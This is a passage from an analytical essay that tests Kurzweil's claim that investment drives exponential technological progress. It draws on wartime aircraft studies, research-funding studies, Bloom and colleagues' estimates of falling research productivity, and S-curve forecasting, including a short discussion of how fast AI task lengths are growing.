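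The researchers also had to guess how much experience firms had before the war. They estimated that American firms had built about 60,000 aircraft before it and 300,000 during it, so they credited every aircraft model, even entirely new ones, with prior experience equal to a fifth of its wartime production. Other assumptions change the results, often by increasing the share attributed to time, but that share stays below about 70 percent unless the assumptions are implausible.

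The share of the decline due to experience depends on how fast experience grows, so it will not always be half. If cumulative production of the 523 products had grown twice as fast, experience would have accounted for well over half of the decline, by the same estimates. In a peacetime industry that grows slowly, time would account for more of it.

The time trend includes every improvement unrelated to a firm's experience with the particular product, such as better machine tools, new materials and discoveries made elsewhere, and somebody usually paid for those. The effect of experience may also include research, because firms and governments tend to do more research on the products they make most of. Lafond and colleagues had no monthly research budgets for each product, so they can show that large orders lower costs, but not whether the savings came from workers gaining experience or from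 engineers doing research.

### Aircraft plants under pressure

Even in wartime, the government may have sent more orders to plants it expected to fill them. Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, found clear signs of this in monthly records from 61 aircraft plants. The production lines that had built the most aircraft by May 1945 were already more productive 16 months earlier. Some of what earlier researchers called learning from experience was therefore the result of the government choosing good plants.

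Ilzetzki's solution relies on military strategy. Efficiency might determine which of two bomber plants got an order, but the choice between bombers and fighters depended on the war. Britain needed fighters in 1940 and 1941, while American strategy after Pearl Harbor called for bombers. He therefore predicted each production line's orders from the output of all other lines that made the same broad type of aircraft. This separates changes in orders caused by strategy from those caused by a plant's own performance.

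When demand for a line's aircraft rose by 1 percent, the line's productivity rose by about a third of a percent within a year. The productivity measure accounts for changes in labour, factory space and how intensively the plant used that space, so longer shifts or bigger buildings alone don't explain the rise. Across the industry, labour and factory space both grew about 2.5-fold between early 1942 and the peak, while the number of aircraft grew 3.5-fold. The same labour and factory space therefore produced about 40 percent more aircraft, and the aircraft were also getting larger.

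In response to new orders, labour productivity rose about 60 percent more at plants already running close to capacity than at plants with more slack, and total factor productivity rose about twice as much. A plant with idle machines can meet new orders by switching them on, but a plant at capacity has to find a better way of working. Many aircraft makers switched from building planes almost by hand to using production lines with interchangeable parts. The busiest plants also sent more work to subcontractors and kept absenteeism down.

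The two wartime studies disagree about how orders raise productivity. Lafond and colleagues found that current monthly output hardly mattered once they had allowed for experience and time. Ilzetzki found that the effect of experience soon faded once he had allowed for current output. He doesn't think this refutes learning, since a burst of orders raises a plant's output and experience together. But the difference would matter for a feedback loop, because a firm can build its next improvement on knowledge it keeps, but not on gains that disappear when the pressure ends. Ilzetzki's estimates become too uncertain after about a year to show whether the gains lasted.

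Both studies show that demand can raise productivity, but much of the aircraft makers' improvement came from copying mass-production methods that carmakers had used for decades. An industry at the frontier, as chipmaking usually is, has to invent new methods, which is harder. The wartime pressure may also have led to invention, since plants that produced a lot during the war took out more patents in the following decade, though only if they had been running near capacity.

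### Research grants and patents

Kurzweil's argument depends more on research budgets than on orders for finished products. The effect of research funding is harder to study because results can appear many years later and in unexpected places. Funders also try to pick promising fields. If cancer research gets more money just as scientists make a breakthrough, any new drugs that follow might have arrived without the increase.

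The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research, has a rule that helps answer this question. Committees of scientists score grant applications, and each institute must fund its applications in order of rank until its budget runs out. An application just below the cutoff gets nothing, even though it may be practically as good as one just above it that gets funded.

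Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, used these near misses. They divided medical research into areas, each combining a disease, a scientific approach and a year. In each area, they expected about half of the applications within a narrow band around the cutoff to be funded. If eight applications fell in the band and six were funded, the area received a windfall of two grants. Since windfalls are close to random, they should be unrelated to how promising an area is.

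Azoulay and colleagues found that an extra $10 million in NIH funding for a research area led to 2.7 additional patents by private firms, or roughly one for every two or three grants. They counted all private patents in related areas, including those that didn't cite NIH work, so the total would not have risen if public money had merely replaced research that companies would have done anyway. About half of the additional patents concerned a different disease from the one the grant was meant for.

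This is strong evidence that research money produces inventions, at least in medicine. It is less clear how much progress 2.7 patents represent, because a few patents are worth a great deal and most are worth very little. The study also compares areas that got slightly more money with areas that got slightly less, so it doesn't show what would happen if the whole budget doubled.

Research on other programmes suggests the same. *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) cites Myers and Lanahan, who found that US Department of Energy grants to small businesses greatly benefited other firms' research. It also cites Gross and Sampat, who found that research programmes during the Second World War helped technology clusters grow long afterwards. But researchers may be more likely to study programmes known for their success. *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*,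 a review of this literature, raises the related concern that results from any single programme may not hold for public research in general.

### Research budgets and the whole economy

Fieldhouse and Mertens avoid this problem by studying most of the research that the US government has funded since the war. They went through the budgets of five agencies, including the NIH, NASA and the Department of Defense, from 1947 to 2019, and found 257 significant changes in research funding. For each one, they read budget documents, speeches, committee reports and newspapers to learn why politicians had made it. They excluded 46 changes that were responses to the state of the economy, such as stimulus packages. Most of the others had long-term aims, such as putting a man on the moon or reducing deaths from cancer.

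They then traced what happened over the next fifteen years. Their results refer to an increase in funding that raises the government's research capital, its accumulated and depreciated stock of past research spending, by 1 percent at the peak. For research outside defence they found these effects:

| | Increase | Years after the funding decision |
|---|---|---|
| People working in research | up to 0.5% | 3 to 8 |
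| Patents, weighted by their value to investors | up to 2% | 7 to 13 |
| New science and engineering doctorates | more than 1% | about 10 |
| Total factor productivity of businesses | about 0.2% | 8 to 15 |

The changes come in a plausible order, with researchers first, inventions next and productivity last, which makes a causal explanation more believable than a single correlation between budgets and growth would. The pattern also holds when Fieldhouse and Mertens leave out NASA, whose budget changed more than any other during the space race, though the estimates become less precise.

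Some of the gain in productivity came indirectly, because state and local governments built more schools, roads and other infrastructure after the funding increases. Excluding this indirect gain, Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that 1 percent more nondefence research capital raises business productivity by about 0.06 percent. Nondefence research capital averages only 3.9 percent of GDP, so adding 1 percent to it costs about 0.04 percent of GDP once and yields about 0.06 percent a year, a return of roughly 150 percent. Their own estimates of the return range from 140 to 210 percent.

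So research can be an excellent investment without greatly speeding up growth. The same estimate implies that if the government doubled its nondefence research capital, business productivity would end up about 4 percent higher. That figure is for the whole economy, and a particular technology could respond far more strongly.

Defence research led to no such lasting rise in productivity within fifteen years, though the estimates were imprecise. Secrecy may keep military discoveries from spreading, and a larger share of the money goes to developing particular products instead of basic research. The benefits might also take longer than fifteen years to appear. Fieldhouse and Mertens cite a study of several rich countries by Moretti and colleagues that did find gains from defence research, so the question is still open, but the effect of research money seems to depend a great deal on what it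 is for.

These delays would slow the feedback loop. If an increase in funding takes around a decade to raise productivity, and only then attracts further funding, the loop would repeat about twice between now and 2045, when Kurzweil predicts the Singularity. Companies that develop a new chip or program get results sooner because they work closer to the finished product. But they draw on basic research, which does have long delays, so a surge of money can speed up development well before it adds to the discoveries that later development will need.

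### When money raises pay

A larger research budget does not always buy more research. Training a scientist takes years, so when funding rises suddenly, employers mostly compete for existing scientists. If a budget grows by 10 percent and salaries rise by 6 percent as a result, the funder can afford only about 4 percent more people. In the extreme case, the whole increase goes to higher salaries, and the same people do the same work.

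The results in the table suggest that the extreme case isn't typical. The number of people working in research rose by up to half a percent, so the money bought more than higher salaries. But the increase took at least three years to appear, and the additional doctorates took seven or eight. Pay may well have risen in the meantime. A funding boom should therefore buy less research per dollar at first than later, once students have had time to respond to the better career prospects.

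Wartime factories were partly protected from this. The government froze aircraft industry wages at their March 1942 level, had to approve any increase, and limited manufacturers' profits. A modern investment boom has no such controls, so more of the money can go to scarce specialists and suppliers. The wartime results may therefore overstate what a sudden surge of private investment would achieve.

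### Why don't wars and depressions show in Kurzweil's curve?

Kurzweil says his computing curve did not slow during the Great Depression or accelerate during the Second World War, when the US government's research spending grew very fast. We would expect both changes if spending drives progress.

The war may have affected the pace of progress. The break that Nordhaus found in computing speed dates from around then, and the doubling time in Kurzweil's own figures shortened soon afterwards. Governments paid for much of the research that the war demanded, but we can't separate the effect of their money from the effect of the switch to electronic computers. Still, the timing of the speed-up makes computing a poor example of progress unaffected by world wars.

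A more general reply is that even a large change in funding would be hard to see. In the earlier example, a technology doubles every two years, with β at 0.2 and research effort growing by 7 percent a year. If research effort drops to half its normal path for four years and then recovers completely, the technology is about one doubling behind at the end of the four years. Ten years later it is only half a doubling behind, because the easier improvements it missed are still available. In Kurzweil's model, where research doesn't get harder, the loss is also about one doubling, but it is permanent.

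Halving research effort for four years would severely harm any industry, but in computing it would be hard to see on Kurzweil's chart. He counts 56 doublings since 1939, and the loss of one would disappear among the scattered points. Even ten years at half effort would lose only about two doublings. The smooth curve is therefore compatible with money having a strong effect on progress, as his investment loop requires. But for the same reason, he can't use the curve to show that outside events don't matter.

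Kurzweil could also reply that total spending on computing was steadier than the history of the twentieth century suggests. Armies, banks, governments, businesses and eventually households all bought computers, and when one group cut back, others may have kept buying. This is plausible, but supporting it would take spending data, which his chart doesn't include.

Spaceflight depended on far fewer customers, and the effect of funding is easy to see there. In *From Sputnik to Starship*, Terzi and Nicoli (2026) collected data on more than 4,400 rocket launches. In 2024 dollars, the average cost of putting a kilogram into orbit fell from about $87,000 in 1960 to roughly $20,000 during the race to the moon. After the Apollo programme ended and NASA retired its giant Saturn V rocket, the cost rose slightly, then stayed about the same until the early 1990s. It has since fallen to about $3,900.

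Part of the pause reflects the loss of one very large rocket. But the pause lasted about two decades, and cumulative payload kept growing during that time as countries launched more rockets, so the pause fits Wright's law no better than Moore's. Over the whole period, Wright's law fits only slightly better than Moore's.

The kind of customer seems to have mattered as much as the amount of money. During the Cold War, cost fell 17 percent with each doubling of cumulative payload, compared with about 44 percent afterwards. Governments wanted prestige and reliability, and they preferred their own country's rockets at almost any price. Before 1995, individual families of rockets became more expensive on average, and the overall cost fell only because more of the payload went up on cheaper ones. Private satellite owners cared about the price, so manufacturers had a reason to lower it as these customers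 became more important.

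## Does each further step of progress take more research?

The chip industry's research effort rose 18-fold from 1971 to 2014, but the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, growing 35 percent a year. If money speeds up progress, that growth should have become much faster. Bloom and colleagues, who report these figures in the final version of their article (2020), found much the same in farming, medicine, individual firms and the US economy. Research effort rises steeply while growth stays level or slows, so each researcher contributes a smaller percentage improvement than before.

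In Kurzweil's model β is zero, so research productivity never falls and 18 times the effort gives 18 times the growth rate. If that were right, transistor counts would have been doubling every 40 days by 2014.

### Counting researchers

Bloom and colleagues calculate an effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average income of American men with at least four years of college. If a laboratory's budget quadruples from $10 million to $40 million while that income doubles from $50,000 to $100,000, its effective number of researchers only doubles, from 200 to 400. Without this correction, research would seem to become less productive whenever researchers' pay rose.

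For chips, Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of about thirty companies, including Intel, Fairchild, Texas Instruments and Motorola. Several of these companies also make other things, so Bloom's team used the share of their patents that concern semiconductors to estimate how much of their research was relevant. The 1970s needed special care because leaving out an early firm would make the later increase in research spending look too large.

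Other reasonable choices give different increases. The last two columns of this table assume that transistor counts grew by 35 percent a year throughout:

| Research counted | Fall in research productivity, 1971–2014 | Implied β | Extra effort needed for each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 0.19 | 14% |
| Narrow definition | 8-fold | 0.14 | 10% |
| Broad definition, less weight on conglomerates | 26-fold | 0.22 | 16% |
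| Intel only | 347-fold | 0.39 | 31% |

Intel alone is a poor guide because it was a very young company in 1971. The other rows agree fairly well, but their differences matter for the investment loop. For the loop to sustain exponential growth, each doubling of the technology must bring in 10 percent more research if β is 0.14, or 16 percent more if β is 0.22.

The blog Nintil went through the same data looking for a selection of firms that would make the decline in research productivity disappear. Intel may have become worse at research, since its research spending grew almost three times as much as that of its rival AMD between 1996 and 2015, but AMD's processors later improved more. So Nintil left out chip designers and counted only the manufacturer TSMC and the companies that supply equipment to chip factories. Their research effort still rose about eightfold between 1995 and 2015. Some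 of that rise reflects TSMC's growth from a much smaller company, but Nintil concluded that no plausible selection of firms would give constant research productivity.

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, tried to overturn the 18-fold figure with four adjustments. They started from the narrow definition, which reduces the increase to eightfold. They then assumed that half of the remaining research concerned other uses of semiconductors, such as solar cells and sensors. They also assumed that the typical researcher had become only a quarter as productive, because the best people had moved into software, and that ageing companies had become half as good at using ideas. Together, these adjustments turn the 18-fold increase into a halving.

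Guzey and colleagues themselves consider this result, constant research productivity, implausible. They offer the calculation to show how much the estimate leaves out. The result depends mostly on the assumption about talent, which is a guess. The last adjustment also wouldn't help Kurzweil. If chip companies have become slow and bureaucratic, a dollar of research buys less progress than it used to, whether or not good ideas have become scarcer.

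### Drugs and Eroom's law

Drug development is known as the opposite of computing. New drugs have tended to cost more and more to develop, a trend people in the field call Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards).

Bloom and colleagues compared the pharmaceutical industry's research effort with the number of new molecular entities (drugs with an active ingredient new to the market) that the US Food and Drug Administration approves each year. Between 1970 and 2015, research effort rose about 15-fold and yearly approvals rose about threefold, so each new drug took roughly five times as much research in 2015 as in 1970.

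Research effort on new drugs grew by 6 percent a year, nearly as fast as in chips, but transistor counts rose more than a millionfold over a slightly shorter period. An improvement in chips usually multiplies the effect of earlier ones, whereas a new drug mostly adds one more treatment. Better chips also help engineers design the next generation, while a better blood-pressure pill does little to help chemists find its successor. A forecaster therefore can't tell from rising budgets alone that a technology will improve exponentially.

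Counting approvals is a crude measure because it gives a minor drug the same weight as one that transforms the treatment of a disease. Increased regulation could also explain part of the extra cost. Bloom and colleagues do not estimate β for drugs because nobody knows by what percentage a typical new drug improves medicine.

### Crops, diseases and firms

Crop yields are easier to measure. American farmers roughly doubled their harvest per acre between 1960 and the 2010s, and Bloom and colleagues compared this growth with public and private research on four crops. They measured research effort in two ways, first counting only research on the plants themselves, such as cross-breeding and genetic modification, and then adding research on protecting crops, such as work on better pesticides.

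| Crop, 1969–2009 | Rise in seed research | Fall in its productivity | Fall when crop protection is included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | 23-fold | 52-fold | 12-fold |
| Soybeans | 23-fold | 19-fold | 6-fold |
| Wheat | 6-fold | 12-fold | 4-fold |
| Cotton | 11-fold | 4-fold | none (a rise) |

For corn and wheat, research productivity fell even more than research effort rose, because yield growth also slowed. Cotton is the exception, since its research productivity rose if research on crop protection is counted.

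For diseases, Bloom and colleagues measured output as the years of life saved by falling death rates, and effort as the number of scientific publications. In 1985, each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006 the figure was just over one. But productivity had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so research in a field may get easier before it gets harder. Over the whole period, cancer research productivity fell by a factor of nearly five per clinical trial, but only 1.2 per publication of any kind. The number of clinical trials may have grown partly because medical researchers came to expect them.

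Bloom and colleagues also compared the growth of publicly traded American firms with their research spending. Among the 469 firms they could follow for three decades, research effort rose almost fourfold and sales growth per unit of effort fell ninefold. Fewer than one firm in twenty had roughly constant research productivity. Census data on manufacturers also showed a decline in research productivity, even when effort was measured simply by the number of scientists. A later study by Boeing and Hünermund, mentioned by Nintil, used the same method and found declines in Germany and China.

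I would expect some of this decline even if research were not getting harder, since young firms often grow fast and then mature.

 Sales also depend on marketing, competition and luck, so the firm-level results are weaker evidence than those for chips and crops.

### The whole economy

Research might get harder in every field while new fields keep opening, as electricity, electronics and gene editing did after steam. A study of individual technologies could therefore miss the most important source of progress. If new fields made up for the growing difficulty of research in old ones, research productivity across the whole economy should have held steady.

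Research productivity in the United States fell 41-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, according to Bloom and colleagues. Research effort rose 23-fold, while the growth of total factor productivity slowed somewhat. Their broad measure of effort includes investment in software, books, music and films. They calculate that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep the economy growing at a constant rate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites their published estimate of 3.1 for the whole economy's β, which measures how quickly research productivity falls as technology improves. The 2017 draft put it slightly higher, at 3.4.

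Guzey and colleagues object that total factor productivity is a terrible measure of innovation. In the United States it fell by about 2 percent between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose 16 percent and life expectancy rose 2.6 years. Italy's total factor productivity was lower in 2019 than in 1970, though Italian technology clearly had not gone backwards. The statistics also miss most of the value of free products. When Wikipedia displaced printed encyclopedias, people got far more information, but encyclopedia sales disappeared from economic output.

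These are good reasons to distrust the exact figure of 3.1. If true growth had always been twice as fast as measured growth, β would be about half as large. But measurement error would have to be enormous to bring β down to zero. Research productivity could have stayed constant only if growth in the 2000s was 41 times the official rate. If the official rate was 1 percent a year, true growth would have been about 41 percent, far more than the value of free internet products could plausibly explain.

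### Why does research productivity fall so fast in chips?

Chips have the lowest β of any technology that Bloom and colleagues measured, apart from cotton under the broader definition of research. Yet research productivity has fallen faster in chips than in the economy as a whole:

| | Yearly fall in research productivity | β | Effort needed to keep the same growth rate after one doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
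| Chips | 6.8% | 0.2 | 1.15 times |
| Firms, by sales | 11.1% | 1.1 | 2.1 times |
| US economy | 5.1% | 3.1 | 8.6 times |
| Corn, seed research only | 9.9% | 7.2 | 150 times |

The two facts are consistent because β measures how much research productivity falls with each doubling of the technology, not with each year. One doubling of transistor counts lowers research productivity by only about 13 percent, but the counts doubled more than twenty times between 1971 and 2014, and twenty-one reductions of 13 percent leave about a nineteenth of the original productivity. Each doubling of the economy's total factor productivity makes further growth much harder, but one doubling takes more than forty years.

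The productivity of chip research also fell quickly because companies did so much of it. Almost every industry can use better chips, and Bloom and colleagues suggest that demand for them grew so fast that firms kept expanding research despite its falling productivity. A low β makes this worthwhile, because extra effort still produces a lot of progress.

### How solid are the estimates of β?

Bloom and colleagues calculate β by dividing the rate at which research productivity falls by the growth rate of the technology. In chips, research productivity falls by about 7 percent a year and transistor counts grow by 35 percent, so β is 0.2. They take the 35 percent from Moore's law and assume that it was constant. With constant growth, research productivity must fall at the same rate as research effort rises, so β equals the growth rate of effort divided by the growth rate of the technology.

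That calculation can't show whether effort caused the progress. Suppose transistor counts would have grown by 35 percent a year no matter how much firms spent, and research budgets grew by 7 percent a year only because sales did. The division would still give a β of 0.2. Wright's law has the same weakness, as Sahal showed. A better test would need a period in which chip firms suddenly cut or expanded their research, to show whether progress responded as the equation predicts.

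Some of the fall in research productivity may also come from researchers duplicating each other's work instead of from problems getting harder. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* allows for this by raising the number of researchers to the power of 3/4, which lowers the estimates of β. For chips, β would fall from about 0.2 to 0.15. But Bloom and colleagues point out that the effort needed to maintain the trend is the same under either explanation. If progress was steady while effort doubled every decade, effort has to keep doubling every decade to maintain it.

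The evidence against constant research productivity is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular value of β. The best evidence that research money causes progress comes from studies in other fields, such as those of medical grants in the previous section.

### What a positive β does to Kurzweil's argument

When β is above zero, investment must grow exponentially to sustain an exponential trend. To keep transistor counts doubling every two years for another 43 years, chip research would have to grow another 18-fold, to more than 300 times its 1971 level.

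This growth in research doesn't necessarily speed up the trend, and in chips it didn't. That result fits the modest version of the investment argument but contradicts Kurzweil's. Romer's model shares Kurzweil's assumption that research productivity is constant, but Romer no longer defends it. In a 2018 interview quoted by Guzey and colleagues, he said that his model predicted much too fast an acceleration as the number of researchers grew, and that Jones was right to add some kind of diminishing returns.

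Kurzweil could object that the right measure is calculations per dollar, which have doubled roughly every sixteen to eighteen months, rather than transistor counts, which have doubled every two years. With this faster growth and the same research effort, β is about 0.14. That estimate is rough because it omits research on computer design and software that also made calculations cheaper, and including it could raise or lower β. Even so, if research productivity had been constant, the growth rate of calculations per dollar would have risen about as much as research effort did, and it did not.

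Kurzweil's argument about better tools faces a similar problem. Chip designers had vastly better computers in 2014 than in 1971. Measured research productivity already includes any help those computers gave, yet it still fell. Better tools may have helped a great deal, but not enough to offset the increasing difficulty of each further step.

### Is a doubling the right unit?

The economist Brad DeLong finds it odd to describe this as ideas getting harder to find. DeLong (2017), in *Must-Read*, was responding to an early draft that estimated a 25-fold rise in research effort. Chips had by then doubled in density about 25 times, making them more than 30 million times as dense. The latest doubling therefore added tens of millions of times as many transistors as the first and took 25 times the research. DeLong sees no reason to be surprised that research effort rose, or to treat exponential growth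 as the default.

Guzey and colleagues make the same point with the published figures. The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 1.16 million times as many per year in 2014 as in 1971. There were 18 times as many researchers, so each added about 64,000 times as many transistors. Research productivity has therefore risen about 64,000-fold if an idea adds a fixed number of transistors, but fallen 18-fold if an idea adds a fixed percentage.

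Both descriptions follow from the same equation. Multiplying the growth rate by A gives the absolute improvement per year:

dA/dt = α · S · A^(1−β)

The absolute gain per researcher is proportional to A^(1−β). For chips, β is 0.2, so the gain rises almost as fast as the technology itself. If β were 1, each researcher would keep adding the same amount, and if it were above 1, each would add less as the technology improved. DeLong's objection therefore holds for chips but not for the economy as a whole, where β is about 3. The number of researchers has multiplied since the war, but the yearly increase in the economy's productivity has stayed about the same, as Philippon found.

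Bloom and colleagues concede that ideas have no natural unit, and write that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title for their paper. They usually measure progress as percentage growth, but they measured medical progress in years of life gained, because life expectancy rises by constant amounts. Guzey and colleagues object that choosing the unit to match past progress guarantees a steady output of ideas, so any rise in the number of researchers must appear as a fall in their productivity.

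The complaint is fair about the title, and it is also a reason to distrust comparisons between medicine and chips. But it doesn't help the investment argument, which is about exponential growth and therefore about percentages. A forecaster who expects chips to keep doubling every two years needs to know how much research the next doubling will take, however impressive that doubling is in absolute terms. In their reply to Guzey and colleagues, Bloom and colleagues add that if productivity grows only linearly while research grows exponentially, exponential growth must be even harder to achieve.

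### Harder to find, or harder to profit from?

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) raise another objection in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They accept that growth takes more research but deny that researchers are running out of ideas. They followed the patents of American firms over 45 years, looking separately at how much research each patent took and how much growth came with it. Patents per unit of research rose on average, and the link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth stayed fairly steady, but the part of firms' growth that patents don't explain declined.

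The magazine Asterisk gives figures from an earlier version of the study. The average firm's ratio of patents to research spending rose by 50 percent after 1977, but the ratio varied so much that the researchers couldn't be confident of an increase. Breakthrough patents per dollar of research tripled. A patent counts as a breakthrough if its text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, which suggests that other inventors built on it.

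On this view, the problem lies in how inventions reach the economy. Asterisk attributes it to weaker competition, citing research by Decker and colleagues. They found that the typical firm's productivity kept growing at its old rate, but the more productive firms stopped winning customers from the less productive ones. A good idea then does less for the economy because the firm that has it doesn't expand.

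This challenge to Bloom and colleagues is weaker if a patent now represents less invention than it did in 1977. Firms sometimes patent to block competitors or protect themselves from lawsuits, and if they do so more often, the number of patents will rise without any increase in ideas. The measure of breakthroughs deals with part of this problem, but similar wording is an imperfect sign of a patent's importance. Weak competition also can't explain the results for chips, where Bloom and colleagues counted the transistors on products that companies made.

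For the economy as a whole, Fort and colleagues may well be right about the cause. That would matter to governments, which can do more about weak competition than about a shortage of discoveries. But the investment loop would be weaker either way, because each unit of growth would still take more research. Fort and colleagues also found that the stock market values the average patent less than it used to. If firms are earning less from their inventions, progress will attract less investment, which would weaken the loop further.

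### Can better ways of finding ideas keep up?

Nintil asks why problems should get harder faster than tools get better, which the equation does not explain. Physicists at CERN face a far more complex task than Marie Curie did, but they have computers and materials that she lacked.

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, thinks that over the long run each further step doesn't take more research. In *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"*, he accepts that exponential growth requires exponentially increasing inputs, but argues that people also get better at finding ideas. Progress has accelerated over most of history, whereas if rising difficulty were the only factor, it would have been fastest among hunter-gatherers, who had every easy discovery still ahead of them. Crawford regards the slowdown of the last fifty years as an aberration and sees no reason why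 difficulty should permanently rise faster than people's ability to find ideas.

The long acceleration is a strong argument against the view that a positive β must halt progress, but it is weaker evidence that research productivity will recover. The estimates for the US economy cover more than seventy years, and research productivity fell for most of that time even though researchers acquired computers, better instruments and the internet. Crawford also counts "more total inputs" among the ways people get better at finding ideas. To that extent he agrees with Bloom and colleagues, since past acceleration depended on more people and money going into research, and repeating it would require those inputs to keep growing.

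## Can new technologies and growing budgets keep an exponential trend going?

An exponential trend can end because the technology reaches a limit or because its funding and workforce stop growing. Kurzweil expects new technologies to get around the limits but says little about funding. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, thinks the limits are much closer than Kurzweil believes.

### The S-curve objection

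In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) argues that natural growth that looks exponential always turns out to be the early part of an S-curve. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply quickly while there is plenty of grass and stop when the field is full. A new product sells faster and faster as word spreads, until most people who want it have it.

The simplest S-curve is the logistic, which grows in proportion to both the growth already achieved and the growth that remains. Its equation is

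X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where M is the ceiling, t₀ is the time at which X reaches half the ceiling, and k determines how steeply the curve rises. The percentage growth rate at any moment is k(1 − X/M). While X is tiny compared with M, this is almost exactly k, so growth is practically exponential. At a tenth of the ceiling the growth rate has dropped by a tenth, and at half the ceiling it has dropped by half.

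Modis calculated how far an S-curve falls behind the exponential it started on. When the S-curve is at 10 percent of its ceiling, the exponential is 11 percent higher, and at half the ceiling it is twice as high. Modis considers a 15 percent gap, which occurs at 13 percent of the ceiling, large enough that nobody would still confuse the two. From that point, the technology can grow only about sevenfold more, or a little under three doublings.

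He also claims that nothing can seriously affect society until it has reached about a tenth of its ceiling, just as a seedling less than a tenth of a tree's final height can still be killed by rabbits. If so, computers, which were already transforming society, could have improved little more than tenfold from then on. But the growth in transistor counts contradicts this. Computers had changed offices, banks and laboratories by 2000, when Intel's processors had up to 42 million transistors. The best chips of 2022 had 114 billion, about 2,700 times as many, according to the philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024).

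### Why early data don't reveal the ceiling

Suppose that three technologies start at a level of 1 and at first double every two years. One is truly exponential, and the other two follow logistic curves with very different ceilings:

| Years | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1 million | Ceiling of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 929 |
| 30 | 33,000 | 32,000 | 7,700 |
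| 40 | 1.05 million | 512,000 | 9,900 |

After twenty years, the technology with the lowest ceiling is only 9 percent behind the exponential. The price of solar modules typically moves further than that from its trend in a single year. A forecaster with twenty years of ordinary, noisy data therefore couldn't tell whether the technology would improve elevenfold, a thousandfold or without limit.

Modis's own work has this problem. He fitted one S-curve to world population since 1900, and it levels off at under ten billion people. Another, fitted to population since the time of Christ, levels off at 1.75 trillion around the year 2700. He puts the error on that ceiling at up to 75 percent either way, but even a ceiling 75 percent lower would be more than 400 billion. This range assumes that the data follow a single logistic curve, so it leaves out the biggest uncertainty, which is whether they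 do.

His record of predicting ceilings is mixed. In the late 1980s, when some forecasts for AIDS were catastrophic, he used data up to 1988 to predict that the disease would level off at 2.3 percent of American deaths, and it did by about 1995. But he also expected internet use to stop at around 72 percent of the population in the United States and 67 percent in the European Union, and it has since gone well past both. For transistors, he expected less than an eightfold increase from the level of about 2012, and the chart of his curve ends at 10 billion per processor. Manufacturers now join several pieces of silicon and sell them as one processor, which inflates the count, but even half of 114 billion is far above the top of his chart. He had set that ceiling by assuming that growth would stop by the late 2020s and fitting the curve accordingly, rather than by finding it in the data.

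A recent dispute about AI involves the same difficulty. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that a model completes with 50% success, based on how long they take skilled humans. It reports that this length is growing exponentially. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits S-curves to METR's data instead. The paper estimates that growth from better base models began to slow just after September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and that growth from better reasoning will soon slow too, leading to a plateau. The S-curve model fits the data better than METR's exponential, but it has more parameters, so the paper acknowledges that the comparison isn't rigorous. The plateau hadn't arrived by November 2026, when METR reported that task lengths were doubling about every 3.6 months.

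### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil agrees that each technology follows an S-curve, and in the 2001 essay he describes Moore's law itself as one. He argues that computing as a whole keeps growing exponentially because a new technology takes over whenever an old one runs out. This has happened four times: electromechanical calculators gave way to computers built from relays, then to vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. In a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, Kurzweil adds that the pressure to find a successor grows as the limits of the current technology become apparent. He writes that transistors came along when engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes and still maintain the vacuum.

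Kurzweil could make a stronger argument from economics. Customers want cheap calculations and don't care which technology performs them. As each further improvement in the old technology costs more, alternatives that once looked too expensive become worth developing, and engineers and money can move to them.

Investors also have reason to move early. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, points out that nobody owns the long-term right to attempt most projects, so an investor who waits until a project is very profitable could lose it to a rival. Competition therefore pushes investors to start as soon as they expect an ordinary return. On this account, a promising successor should attract funding well before the old technology stops improving.

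Investors can fund a successor to an old technology only if somebody has an idea for one that could work. Competition makes firms likely to try the available ideas promptly, but it can't guarantee that any of them will be good enough, or that the best will be ready when that technology reaches its limits.

### Does a successor always arrive on time?

The transistor is Kurzweil's best-known example, but its timing doesn't fit his explanation. He dates it to about 1947, and the vacuum-tube computer he mentions predicted Eisenhower's election in 1952. The transistor therefore already existed when vacuum-tube computers were only starting to become a business. It was developed at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company, which wanted better components for telephone networks. Computing had a successor to the vacuum tube ready because another industry had paid for it.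 This supports the hope that useful technologies will keep turning up, but it isn't evidence that an industry nearing its limits will produce one.

Four successful changes are also a small sample. A standard rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace assumes that every success rate was equally likely beforehand. After four successes in four attempts, it gives a five in six chance that the next change will succeed, and about a 62 percent chance that the next three all will. These odds are probably too high, since people study computing because it kept improving.

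In other fields, successor technologies have often arrived late or not at all. Kurzweil concedes to Lanier that transport is "resting at the top of an S-curve", and explains that better communication has met much of the need for travel. He may be partly right, although people still spend a great deal of time and money on travel. His explanation implies that a successor arrives only if enough people still want the improvement. In spaceflight, launch costs stopped falling for at least two decades after the Apollo programme. In energy, oil replaced coal as the leading source in the mid-twentieth century, and a chart Modis published in 1988 showed natural gas gradually replacing oil. Twenty years later, the world was burning much more coal than the chart projected, and gas had a smaller share than projected.

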